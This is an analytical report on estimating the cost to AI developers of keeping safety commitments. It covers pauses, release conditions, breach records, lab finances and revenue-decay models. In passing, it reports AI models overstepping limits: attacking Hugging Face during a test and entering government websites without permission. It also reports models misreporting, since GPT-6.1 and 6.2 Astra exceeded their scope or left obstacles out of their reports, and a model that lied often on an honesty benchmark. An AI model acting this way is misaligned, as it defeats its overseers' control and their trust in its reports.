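# Estimating what it costs AI companies to keep their safety commitments

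## Safety commitments, breach records and why cost matters

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer to do, or refrain from doing, something to make its systems less dangerous. Developers have promised to test models before release, to withhold or stop work on dangerous ones, to set aside computing power for safety research, to restrict some uses and to publish what they find. The first large batch dates from July 2023, when seven companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish policies for handling severe risks. By December 2025 twelve companies had such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models.

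Some of these promises now have weak legal backing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but the developers write the framework themselves. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the largest fine is $1 million per violation.

The commitment cost is the value a developer gives up by keeping a safety commitment, compared with what it would otherwise have done. This can include sales lost to a delay, computers left idle or moved to other work, customers turned away, and a lead lost to a rival. Developers seldom put a figure on it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tightened the security of its research systems in the summer of 2026, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays" but gives no sum. Outsiders have to estimate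 the sum from accounts, prices and assumptions.

### Five kinds of commitment

A release condition makes the release of a model depend on a test result. METR found such conditions in nine of the twelve policies. One of the most precise came from xAI, which develops the Grok models. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI may not deploy any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. A commitment's trigger is the event that brings it into force, in this case a bad score.

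A pause stops work inside the company, whether or not the company plans to sell the result. Eight of the twelve policies provided for one, but that count predates February 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, dropped its pause promise. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Its models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. Early evidence also suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability, at which OpenAI's framework requires safeguards even during development. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported another halt in September, when the company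 also said it expected to pause again.

The best-known promise of computing power for safety is also OpenAI's. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that. One of them said nobody had told the team whether the pledge meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year, which would cost a quarter as much.

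Limits on use keep some customers or requests away from a model, and all twelve policies in METR's survey include them. DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, is an early example of how such limits may affect sales. It went on sale with cautious safety restrictions that also hindered some legitimate work, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney came out with fewer restrictions and found more users. Jan Leike, who later co-led the Superalignment team, describes this case in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* but warns that the products differed in other ways too, so the restrictions may not explain the gap. A newer limit is offering a model to selected partners first, which both OpenAI and Anthropic were doing by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

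The last kind is reporting and outside testing. At the White House in 2023, Google agreed to publish a safety report with every major public model more powerful than the existing state of the art. Nolan and Kahn (2025) found in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in late March 2025. Google also didn't answer when they asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. A longer report appeared in late June, and by August Google was naming the British institute among its testers, according to Fortune (2025).

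### Breach records

A breach record lists the times a developer kept, broke or weakened its commitments. The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind Gallagher's article, keeps one on a site called Watchtower. Other groups turn similar evidence into grades or percentages. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies, and the Future of Life Institute judges in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the companies' frameworks "have weak teeth".

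Gallagher sorts the recent entries by how the developer got around its rule. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for cybersecurity. The rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the rule applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Two outside analysts found no ambiguity in the text. In the same month Google shipped a new version of its Deep Think mode and pointed to safety evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro, an older model. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. xAI published its full framework six months after its own deadline. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the MASK benchmark, and argued that the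 50% limit did not apply to a coding model. Anthropic changed its rule by removing the pause from its policy.

The missing Gemini report, the undelivered computing power and two further cases in Nolan and Kahn's article (a late report from OpenAI on its Deep Research tool and a thin one from Meta on Llama 4) bring the total to nine lapses. Five concern documents or the tests that go into them. That is a bare majority in a small sample selected by the companies' critics, but there are reasons to expect any longer list to lean the same way. Developers owe a report with every major release, and anybody can see when one is missing. They have to pause only when a test goes badly, and they run the tests themselves. The public learns whether a safety team got its share of computing power only through leaks, if at all.

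Reports are also cheap to produce. By the time one is due, the developer has normally run most of the tests it describes, as Google said it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The remaining cost is mostly staff time, whereas withholding a finished model can cost months of sales.

Counting kept promises can rank developers in the wrong order. Suppose two companies each have twenty promises due. The first publishes nineteen reports on time but sells a model that its own rules required it to withhold. The second publishes four of its nineteen reports late but withholds its dangerous model. The first has kept nineteen promises and the second sixteen, yet only the second has given up anything substantial for safety. The first company's punctual reports are weak evidence of what it would do the next time a promise became expensive to keep.

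Cost can distort the record before a trigger is reached. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has written that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since the alternative was to slow down while competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Still, an outsider has reason to check a test result that fell just short of triggering a costly promise. A developer also cannot break a promise it has already withdrawn. After February 2026, Anthropic can train past its old thresholds without adding a breach to the record, so the record has to count weakened promises as well as broken ones.

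### The safety tax

AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as people intend, call the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one the safety tax, or alignment tax. EA Forum summarises two ways of dealing with it that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished. The first is to get the tax paid, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them to coordinate. The second is to reduce it, by favouring kinds of algorithm that are easier to align or by making existing ones easier to align. Safety commitments can do either. For example, a developer that withholds an unsafe model is paying the tax, while one that gives computing power to alignment research is spending now in the hope of a lower tax later.

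Leike's post, which LessWrong's *alignment tax* page lists under January 2023, divides the tax by the form it takes:

- A performance tax is a loss of ability. Leike proposes to measure it by the extra computing power needed to win the ability back. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one in order to match its unaligned counterpart, the tax is 100%.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop.
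- A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a freshly trained model into an acceptably aligned one. This took about nine months for GPT-3, and Leike put it at about three months by the time of writing.

Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model through an API can easily switch to another. Each day of delay also loses revenue if customers would have paid for the unaligned model.

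Safety tax and commitment cost are related but different quantities. Safety tax is the extra cost of a safer system compared with a less safe one. Commitment cost is the extra cost to a developer of keeping a promise compared with a baseline, meaning what that developer would have done had it never made the promise. For example, OpenAI estimates that monitoring its own models adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. The whole 20% is safety tax, but only the part that OpenAI would not have used anyway is commitment cost. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have monitored its models fairly closely even without a promise.

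A commitment can also cost a developer money without affecting the model's performance. If a developer holds back a finished model for two months while outside testers examine it, and they ask for no changes, the developer loses two months of sales even though the model is as capable and as cheap to run as before. The timing of costs also varies. A performance tax accrues with every answer the model gives, while a promise to pause may cost nothing for years and then a great deal in the quarter when it is triggered.

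### How a frontier developer earns and spends money

Estimating what a safety commitment costs a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models, requires knowing roughly how much money the company takes in and spends. Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because in October 2026 it filed a prospectus, the disclosure that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage fees, which customers pay according to how much text and other data the models process, and a smaller part from subscriptions.

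EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.286bn in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.945bn on computing and infrastructure, or about 55 cents for each dollar of revenue. Its operating loss was $693m. Its net loss of $80.7bn has almost no bearing on the cost of keeping a safety commitment, because $72.4bn of it came from revaluing financial instruments such as convertible notes.

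Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.956bn exceeded its revenue for the whole first half, but the company slipped from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567m. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as attributing the loss to $5.0bn of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost far more than long-term ones, and $2.0bn of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Competition on price also led to cuts and discounts that took about $600m off the quarter's revenue growth, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

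OpenAI has published no comparable document, so its figures come from journalists who have seen papers for investors or talked to people who have. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10bn and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9bn. The adjusted figure excludes share-based pay, which came to another $2.6bn according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report on the August pause, gives the unadjusted losses for the first two quarters. The pause came just as investors were complaining that OpenAI's revenue was growing too slowly.

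| 2026, $bn | Anthropic: revenue | Anthropic: operating result | OpenAI: revenue | OpenAI: operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.7 | −1.7 | 5.7 | −9.3 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | +1.0 | 6.7 | −12.3 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | −0.6 | 10.0 | −13.5 |

Anthropic's first-quarter figure is the half-year figure minus the second-quarter figure, and OpenAI's third-quarter result is its adjusted loss plus share-based pay. The revenue columns are not fully comparable because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales, as Dina notes.

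### The example lab

These accounts show the scale of spending but not its breakdown, and the cost of a commitment depends most on that breakdown. Anthropic's $8.945bn is a single sum, but a promise to delay a release affects a different part of the computing bill from a promise to support safety research. The calculations below therefore use an invented developer, called the example lab, with round numbers.

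| Example lab | $bn a month |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.0 |
| Computing power that serves paying customers | 0.8 |
| Computing power for capability research | 2.0 |
| Computing power for safety | 0.2 |
| Contribution (revenue less the cost of serving customers) | 4.2 |

The numbers are illustrative. Monthly revenue of $5.0bn lies between OpenAI's third-quarter average of $3.3bn and Anthropic's of $5.7bn. Total computing costs of $3.0bn are 60% of revenue, slightly above Anthropic's share in the first half. The division of the $3.0bn among customers, capability research and safety is assumed, and a different division would change many of the results.

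Contribution is the most important figure when a promise reduces a lab's sales. A lab that loses a customer loses the fee and saves the computing power that served that customer, but its research bill and long-term computing contracts stay the same (Anthropic's leases and purchase commitments come to about $895bn). The example lab's contribution of $4.2bn a month is roughly $140m a day, so it would take about ten minutes to cover the largest fine under California's SB 53.

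## What counts as the cost of keeping a commitment

Written as a formula, the commitment cost compares two versions of the same developer, one that keeps the promise and one that never made it:

*commitment cost = expected value without the promise − expected value when the developer keeps the promise*

Value here means all future revenue less all future costs, including fines and damages, with distant sums discounted. Expected value is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the example lab has promised to delay a model's release until outside testers finish with it, and the wait will cost $300m in contribution. Releasing the model untested would carry a 2% chance of an accident that testing would have prevented, costing the lab $5bn in damages and lost customers. By waiting, the lab avoids an expected loss of $100m, so the commitment cost is $200m.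 It would be lower if the lab's caution attracted customers.

The cost of keeping a commitment should include only money. If it also took into account everything else a developer cares about, a sincere developer would come out ahead whenever it chose to keep a promise, so no kept promise would have a cost. This applies even to Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against the responsible development of AI.

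### Spending, social cost and harm

Commitment cost includes only the costs that a promise adds, so it differs from both total safety spending and the safety tax. If the example lab would have spent $150m a month on computing power for safety without any promise, a promise to spend its present $200m costs it $50m a month.

The cost to the lab differs from the cost to society. When a lab delays a model, some of its customers buy from a rival instead. If the lab loses $100m of contribution and the rival gains $80m, society loses only the remaining $20m of that contribution. But customers who wanted the delayed model also lose whatever it would have been worth to them above its price, and the lab's accounts don't include that loss.

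The harm a breach would do is a reason to care about a commitment, but it is a poor guide to what keeping the commitment costs. Refusing to help one user design a pathogen might prevent a catastrophe, yet it costs the developer a subscription at most. Holding back a model for six months is very expensive even if the model turns out to be harmless. Harm enters the calculation only where the developer bears it, as in the accident above. Developers may have to bear that part without insurance. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that perhaps not even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, so most of the damage from a real catastrophe would fall on other people and would not count toward the cost of the commitment.

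### The baseline problem

An analyst can find out, at least roughly, what a developer earns while it keeps a commitment, but can only guess what it would have earned without the commitment.

A developer may do a good deal of safety work even without a commitment. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) built a theoretical model of an unregulated developer that can sell to a few users first to learn how harmful its product is. If the developer expects an immediate full release to leave it worse off, it still sells to a small group at a loss to learn whether a full release would be worthwhile. A promise to test before release therefore adds less to the developer's costs than the full cost of testing.

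Evidence for the baseline can come from what the developer did before it made the promise, what it does with products the promise doesn't cover, and what similar companies without the promise do. Rivals are the easiest to observe, but using them as the baseline for an unusually cautious developer will overstate its costs. A withdrawn promise is more informative. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, so if it pauses now, the cost of that pause is part of its baseline.

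Work that the law already requires also costs nothing extra, provided the developer would obey the law. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentioned a possible executive order that could require companies to share new models with government regulators before release. Under such an order, an earlier promise to share them would stop costing anything. California's SB 53 is less simple because it makes developers follow frameworks they write themselves. Without its promises, a developer would have written a less demanding framework and followed that, so the promises in its actual framework still have a cost even though breaking them is now illegal.

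Promises can also overlap. Suppose the example lab has promised both to complete outside tests and to repair any serious fault before release, and both take up the same 30 days. Dropping only one promise would save no time, so each would appear free if priced separately, even though together they cost a month of sales. An analyst should price such promises together and count the month once.

### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

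A delay is especially hard to attribute to a safety commitment, because a model that fails a safety test may be unfit for sale in other ways and so might have been delayed anyway. OpenAI faced this situation in September 2026. It had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026) and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected a major improvement, especially at tasks done without human help.

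On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would hold the model back. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala 2026) describes these as concerning whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and whether it reported the actions it had taken. The next Astra model, GPT-6.2, came out on 17 November (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Depending on which day in October the release had been planned for, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new Astra model, with a midpoint of 32 days.

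How much of that did a safety commitment cause? It is not obvious which commitment it would have been. OpenAI's August slowdown of GPT-6 Astra had a clear basis in its written framework, the possible "critical" cyber rating that Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. In September Jain spoke of a bar and of a comparison with the previous model, and the bar seems to have been a matter of judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through OpenAI's own safety documentation for the successor. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. That is close to one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI released the model anyway. (GPT-6.1 may of course have been much worse.)

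OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes a statement in which Jain called the problem a "trade-off" between staying within scope and "laziness" when a task gets difficult, which is partly about product quality. OpenAI also faced political pressure. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission.

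OpenAI also had commercial reasons to release the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users responded to the news by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. A company that cared only about sales might have released the model with a warning, or fixed the worst behaviour and released it a little later.

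The table gives each of these possibilities a probability. The probabilities and the two-week repair are assumptions, chosen to show the method.

| What OpenAI would have done without the commitment | Assumed probability | Days of delay due to the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Released GPT-6.1 Astra in October | 30% | 32 |
| Made quick repairs and released it two weeks late | 40% | 18 |
| Held it back just the same | 30% | 0 |

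The weighted average is about 17 days, roughly half the delay. Raising the probability of an October release to 60% and splitting the rest equally gives about 23 days. OpenAI had many other reasons to wait, so 17 days looks more likely to be too high than too low.

Some of those days may be due to a different commitment. OpenAI's September training pause had begun the week before and could have slowed any repairs. Outside testing also took time. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives 26 October as the start of SecureBio's access to the successor and 13 November as the date of its final report, four days before the release. Between those dates, SecureBio found that an early variant with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version. GPT-6.1 Astra would also have needed some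 outside testing, so only the extra testing time counts.

A day of delay also cost OpenAI much less than a day of sales. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market, and OpenAI released two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, before GPT-6.2 (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, so its work on that model was not wasted.

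### Cost before, at and after the trigger

The cost of a promise depends on when one estimates it. Suppose the example lab promises to withhold any model that fails a certain safety test. It thinks there is a 10% chance of a failure in any year. If a model fails, the repair is equally likely to take one month or three, and each month of delay costs $200m.

When the lab makes the promise, it expects a cost of $40m a year (10% of $400m). If a model fails, which triggers the promise, the expected cost rises to $400m. The realised cost, known only once the model is on sale, is either $200m or $600m.

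The temptation to break the promise depends on the cost expected at the trigger, because that is what the people deciding believe they can still save. The $40m was an average over years that mostly pass without a failure, so it has no bearing on the decision once a failure has happened. The realised cost can't affect the decision either, because nobody knows it yet. If the repair happens to take one month, an outsider looking back will see a cost of $200m and underestimate how hard the promise was to keep.

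However, a lab that breaks a promise does not return to the baseline of never having made it, because it may lose staff and customers or face a lawsuit over the breach. The financial incentive to break the promise is therefore the remaining cost of keeping it minus the expected penalty for breaking it. The lab above would gain $100m by releasing its failed model if the penalty were $300m, but lose $100m if the penalty were $500m.

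The temptation to break the promise can also grow during a delay. Suppose the first month passes without a repair, and the lab now knows it needs two more. It can't recover the $200m it has already lost, but breaking its promise would save the next $400m. If a rival then releases a better model and the monthly cost rises to $300m, breaking the promise would save $600m, more than at the start.

When a lab decides whether to withdraw a promise before anything has triggered it, the relevant figure is the expected yearly cost. If the lab comes to think failure has a 50% chance each year, it will expect the same promise to cost $200m a year instead of $40m, which gives it a reason to rewrite its policy even though no model has failed. Anthropic may have removed its pause promise for this kind of reason, though its estimates are not public.

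### Estimating a cost that nobody publishes

Outsiders have five main ways to estimate what a commitment costs a company. The most widely usable is to calculate the cost from the company's accounts. The analyst identifies the revenue that the commitment affects, subtracts the variable costs of earning it, multiplies the result by how long the effect lasts, and counts only the share caused by the commitment.

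For GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10bn is about $109m a day. If the new model would have raised revenue by 5%, and each dollar of lost revenue costs 84 cents of contribution, as at the example lab, then 17 days of delay cost about $78m. The estimate is $16m if the model would have raised revenue by only 1%, and $310m if by 20%. The method's main source of error is that the analyst has to guess how much of the revenue reported in the accounts depended on the promise.

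Using the wrong profit margin can distort the estimate nearly as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter. At that margin, a dollar of lost sales would cost the company 11 cents. But this margin, unlike contribution, is calculated after subtracting research costs, so the loss is probably much closer to the example lab's 84 cents.

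An event study estimates the cost from share prices. The analyst estimates how the company's shares usually move with the market, then subtracts that expected movement from the actual movement on the day of the news. Multiplying the remainder, called the abnormal return, by the company's market value gives investors' estimate of what the news was worth. Anthropic's shares had no public market when it filed its prospectus in October 2026, so the nearest equivalent is a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Mowshowitz reads such markets as showing that Anthropic's value fell about 4% on news of its third-quarter revenue. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* values the company at $965bn, based on its latest funding round, so a 4% fall would be about $39bn.

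That news concerned growth, and the method would work poorly for most promises because their costs are small relative to the company's value. A delay costing $100m is about 0.01% of $965bn. If the shares ordinarily rose or fell by 2% a day, or $19bn, the effect of the delay would be undetectable. Event studies might work for a promise that put a large part of the business at risk, but even then they would measure only the effect investors hadn't expected. Morningstar's analyst already tells investors to watch whether safeguards slow down product releases, and Axios wrote that Anthropic's public-benefit status could lead some to discount the stock. If investors have already lowered the price for such reasons, it may not move at all on the day the company keeps its promise.

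A third approach infers what developers must have believed from what they accepted or refused at a known price. For example, Anthropic presumably expected its $5.0bn of short-term computing power in the third quarter of 2026 to be worth at least what it paid. If a commitment had left all of it idle for two weeks, the expected loss would have been at least $760m, assuming each week was worth the same.

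Refusals are harder to interpret. In February 2026 Anthropic declined to let the American government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. As Nolan recounts, President Trump then said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. If those agencies would otherwise have provided 1% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, it lost about $170m that quarter. But Anthropic made its choice before it knew the full response. We can infer that it valued its limits more than the business it expected to lose, which may have been much less than it lost. The main sources of error here are mistaken expectations and mixed motives, since a company may refuse a contract partly to please its staff or other customers.

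With a structural model, the analyst tries to calculate the baseline directly. The analyst writes down what the developer wants, what customers will pay and how uncertain everyone is, fits these to data where possible, and works out the developer's best course with and without the promise. The model by Guerreiro and colleagues is purely theoretical, but a simple numerical example shows how an analyst could use it. Suppose there are 100 possible users who will each pay 10 in each of two periods, and a trial on 20 of them is enough to reveal how harmful the product is. The developer promises to begin with those 20.

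- A cautious developer expects harm of 12 per user, with even odds that the true figure is 4 or 20. It loses 2 on each trial user, or 40 in all. If the harm turns out to be 4, it can then earn 600 from a full release, and if it is 20 it withdraws the product. The trial therefore has an expected benefit of 300. This developer would run it anyway, and the promise costs nothing.
- An optimistic developer thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the harm is only 4, so it expects harm of 8. It would sell to all 100 users at once and gain 200 in the first period. Starting with 20 users gives it 40, so the promise costs 160.

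Both results depend on the model's assumption that harm to outsiders hurts the developer as much as it hurts a household. If the developer ignored that harm, it would sell to everyone immediately and take in 1,000 in the first period instead of 200, so the promise would cost 800. The same promise can therefore cost 0, 160 or 800, depending on beliefs and motives that nobody outside the company can observe. This is the chief weakness of structural models. Fitting one to sales data would not remove it, because once the developer had kept its promise, the data would look the same in all three cases.

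The last method is to ask experts for a range. In a careful survey, the researcher defines the quantity exactly, asks each expert separately for a low, middle and high value, and asks about the baseline in its own question. Leike, for example, informally guessed that alignment work on InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Applied to the example lab's $2.0bn a month of computing power for capability research, that share would be $100m to $400m a month. The range is wide even though Leike knew the project well, and it measures a safety tax rather than a commitment cost. The main danger is bias, because the people who know a developer's costs best usually work for it or used to, and they may have reasons to make its sacrifices look large or its safety work look cheap.

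## Revenue lost when a release is delayed

When a safety commitment delays a finished model, the developer forgoes whatever the model would have added to its contribution during the delay. It may recover some of that money later. If customers would have left after a few months because they wanted something newer, the model still gets those few months, but later. But if they would have left because rivals had caught up, the model has fewer months before that happens, since the delay doesn't slow the rivals down.

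### Why a model earns less over time

Sales of a trained model fall as rivals release better models, its developer replaces it with a successor, and prices come down. The December revision of Zhang and Zhang's *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) measures the effect of each. It uses weekly records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to many companies' models and switch between them easily. Among 28 models that ranked in the top tenth for ability at release and were still on sale a year later, the median model lost 91% of its share of OpenRouter's traffic between its fourth and fifty-second weeks.

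To work out who had gained that share, they assumed that models at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices keep the same appeal. If such a model loses share, the alternatives must have improved, and they could see from the records which ones had grown. By this estimate, newer models from rivals took about 84% of the lost share and the developer's own newer models took 14%. Price changes on older models accounted for almost none of the loss.

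The result depends somewhat on how old a model must be to enter the comparison group. With any minimum age from 12 to 45 weeks, the rivals' share stays between 76% and 90%. At 52 weeks it drops to 53%, but the first year of data contains no models old enough for comparison. In a variant where one company's models compete more closely with each other, the share taken by a developer's own later models rises to about a third.

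Lower prices probably reach customers mainly through new models rather than discounts on old ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (September 2026) announced a successor to June's Claude Fable 5 that costs an estimated 25% less for typical workloads. A customer who switches to the cheaper model because of its price still appears in data like OpenRouter's as lost to a successor.

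The speed of the decline also depends on what customers use the model for. In programming, a leading model lost half its traffic share in nine weeks. This took 22 weeks in legal work and 38 in health, while in translation the share did not decline. Programming makes up half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, so the overall rate is close to the rate for programming.

### How long the earnings last

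A model that loses 91% of its market share loses less revenue if the market is growing. OpenRouter's paid revenue rose about twelvefold over the same 48 weeks, so the median model's revenue in dollars fell by only 8%. OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue grew more slowly, and using their growth instead, Zhang and Zhang estimate a fall of 67–78%, which is equivalent to halving every five to seven months. A leading model's share of revenue halves much faster, in about 12 weeks, but the cost of a delay depends on revenue in dollars.

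Retirement dates are a poor guide to when a model earns its revenue. The median model version from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Mistral stays available for 16 months. By the time the developer announces its retirement, typically after 11 months, its share has fallen to 2.5% of its peak and it has already earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on the marketplace.

Estimates of OpenAI's finances, however, suggest that GPT-5 recovered about 40% of its development cost while it was the company's leading model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's total revenue in that period was about $6bn and that computing for paying and free users cost about $4bn, which leaves a gross profit of about $2bn. (The study gave a lower estimate of the computing costs in January and raised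 it in March.) OpenAI spent about $5bn on research and development in the four months between the release of GPT-5's predecessor, o3, and the launch of GPT-5. Including earlier development would lower the share recovered. Adding GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2, up to February 2026 gives about $4bn of gross profit against more than $7bn of development costs.

This study provides little evidence about how fast a model's earning power falls. GPT-5's four months ended when OpenAI released a successor, and customers had not left by then. OpenAI's revenue was about $1bn in July 2025, $1.7bn in December and $2.1bn the following February, although Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken the original GPT-5 within three months of its launch. OpenAI reportedly produced GPT-5.2 in a "code red" effort to respond to competitors. If so, when a company replaces its own model depends partly on when its rivals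 release theirs.

Scientists keep using models for much longer than OpenRouter's customers do. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, separating papers that used a model as a tool from those that only mentioned it. Use typically rose, peaked and then declined. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about 18 months. A model's lifespan (the time its use stayed above half its peak) was 23% shorter for each later year of release. The year of release predicted lifespan better than a model's size, design or openness did.

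These lifespans can't be used directly to calculate lost revenue, because papers take a long time to appear and many of the models are free to download. But the trend suggests that estimates of how quickly models lose value will need regular updating.

Another figure of 23% comes from the January version of Zhang and Zhang's paper, which used a simulation instead of marketplace data. The simulation illustrates a "Red Queen" effect, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. When one of four companies sharing a market stops improving its model for three years, its market share shrinks at 23% a year.

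The 23% rate follows directly from the assumptions, as the sum of 8% a year for wear and upkeep and 1.5 times an assumed 10% a year of progress at the frontier. A further term raises the rate when a rival pulls ahead. This term would have to add 17 percentage points for the loss to reach 40% a year, and its strength is also an assumption. The reported results are also hard to reconcile with each other. At 23% a year, a market share of 25% would fall to about 13% in three years, but the simulated company ends up with almost nothing. The December version uses the marketplace data to estimate the loss for a developer that stopped releasing models at about 87% a year. The simulated 23% is therefore not useful for estimating the cost of a delay.

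### Calendar decay and age decay

Suppose a new model at first adds *g* a month to a lab's contribution, compared with leaving the old model on sale, and that this addition shrinks at a constant rate *r*. Under calendar decay, the addition depends only on the date. At *t* months after the planned release it is *g*e^(−*rt*), whether the model has been on sale all that time or came out yesterday. A delay of *d* months loses everything the model would have added between the planned and actual release dates, and nothing after that:

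*loss under calendar decay = g(1 − e^(−rd)) / r*

Under age decay, the addition starts to shrink only once the model is released. The lab receives the same sums as before, *d* months late, and loses only the interest. If the interest rate is *i* a month, the model's earnings are worth *g*/(*r* + *i*) on the day of release, and so:

*loss under age decay = g(1 − e^(−id)) / (r + i)*

Suppose a new model at first adds $1bn a month to the example lab's contribution of $4.2bn, and this addition has a half-life of four months. The rate *r* is then 0.173 a month (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4), and the model adds $5.8bn over its life, or 5.8 times its initial monthly contribution. That multiple is plausible, as Zhang and Zhang estimate that a model's lifetime revenue is worth 4.8 to 7.8 months of its early revenue, unless the market grows as fast as OpenRouter has. With interest at 10%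 a year, the losses are as follows.

| Length of delay | Loss under calendar decay, $bn | Loss under age decay, $bn |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| One month | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Three months | 2.34 | 0.14 |
| Six months | 3.73 | 0.27 |

For a one-month delay, the type of decay changes the estimated loss about twentyfold, while its speed has little effect. Under calendar decay, the loss is $0.88bn with a half-life of 12 weeks and $0.95bn with a half-life of seven months. The speed matters more for long delays. A six-month delay would cost $3.1bn with the shorter half-life and $4.5bn with the longer one. Faster calendar decay makes the loss smaller because the later months would have brought in less revenue anyway.

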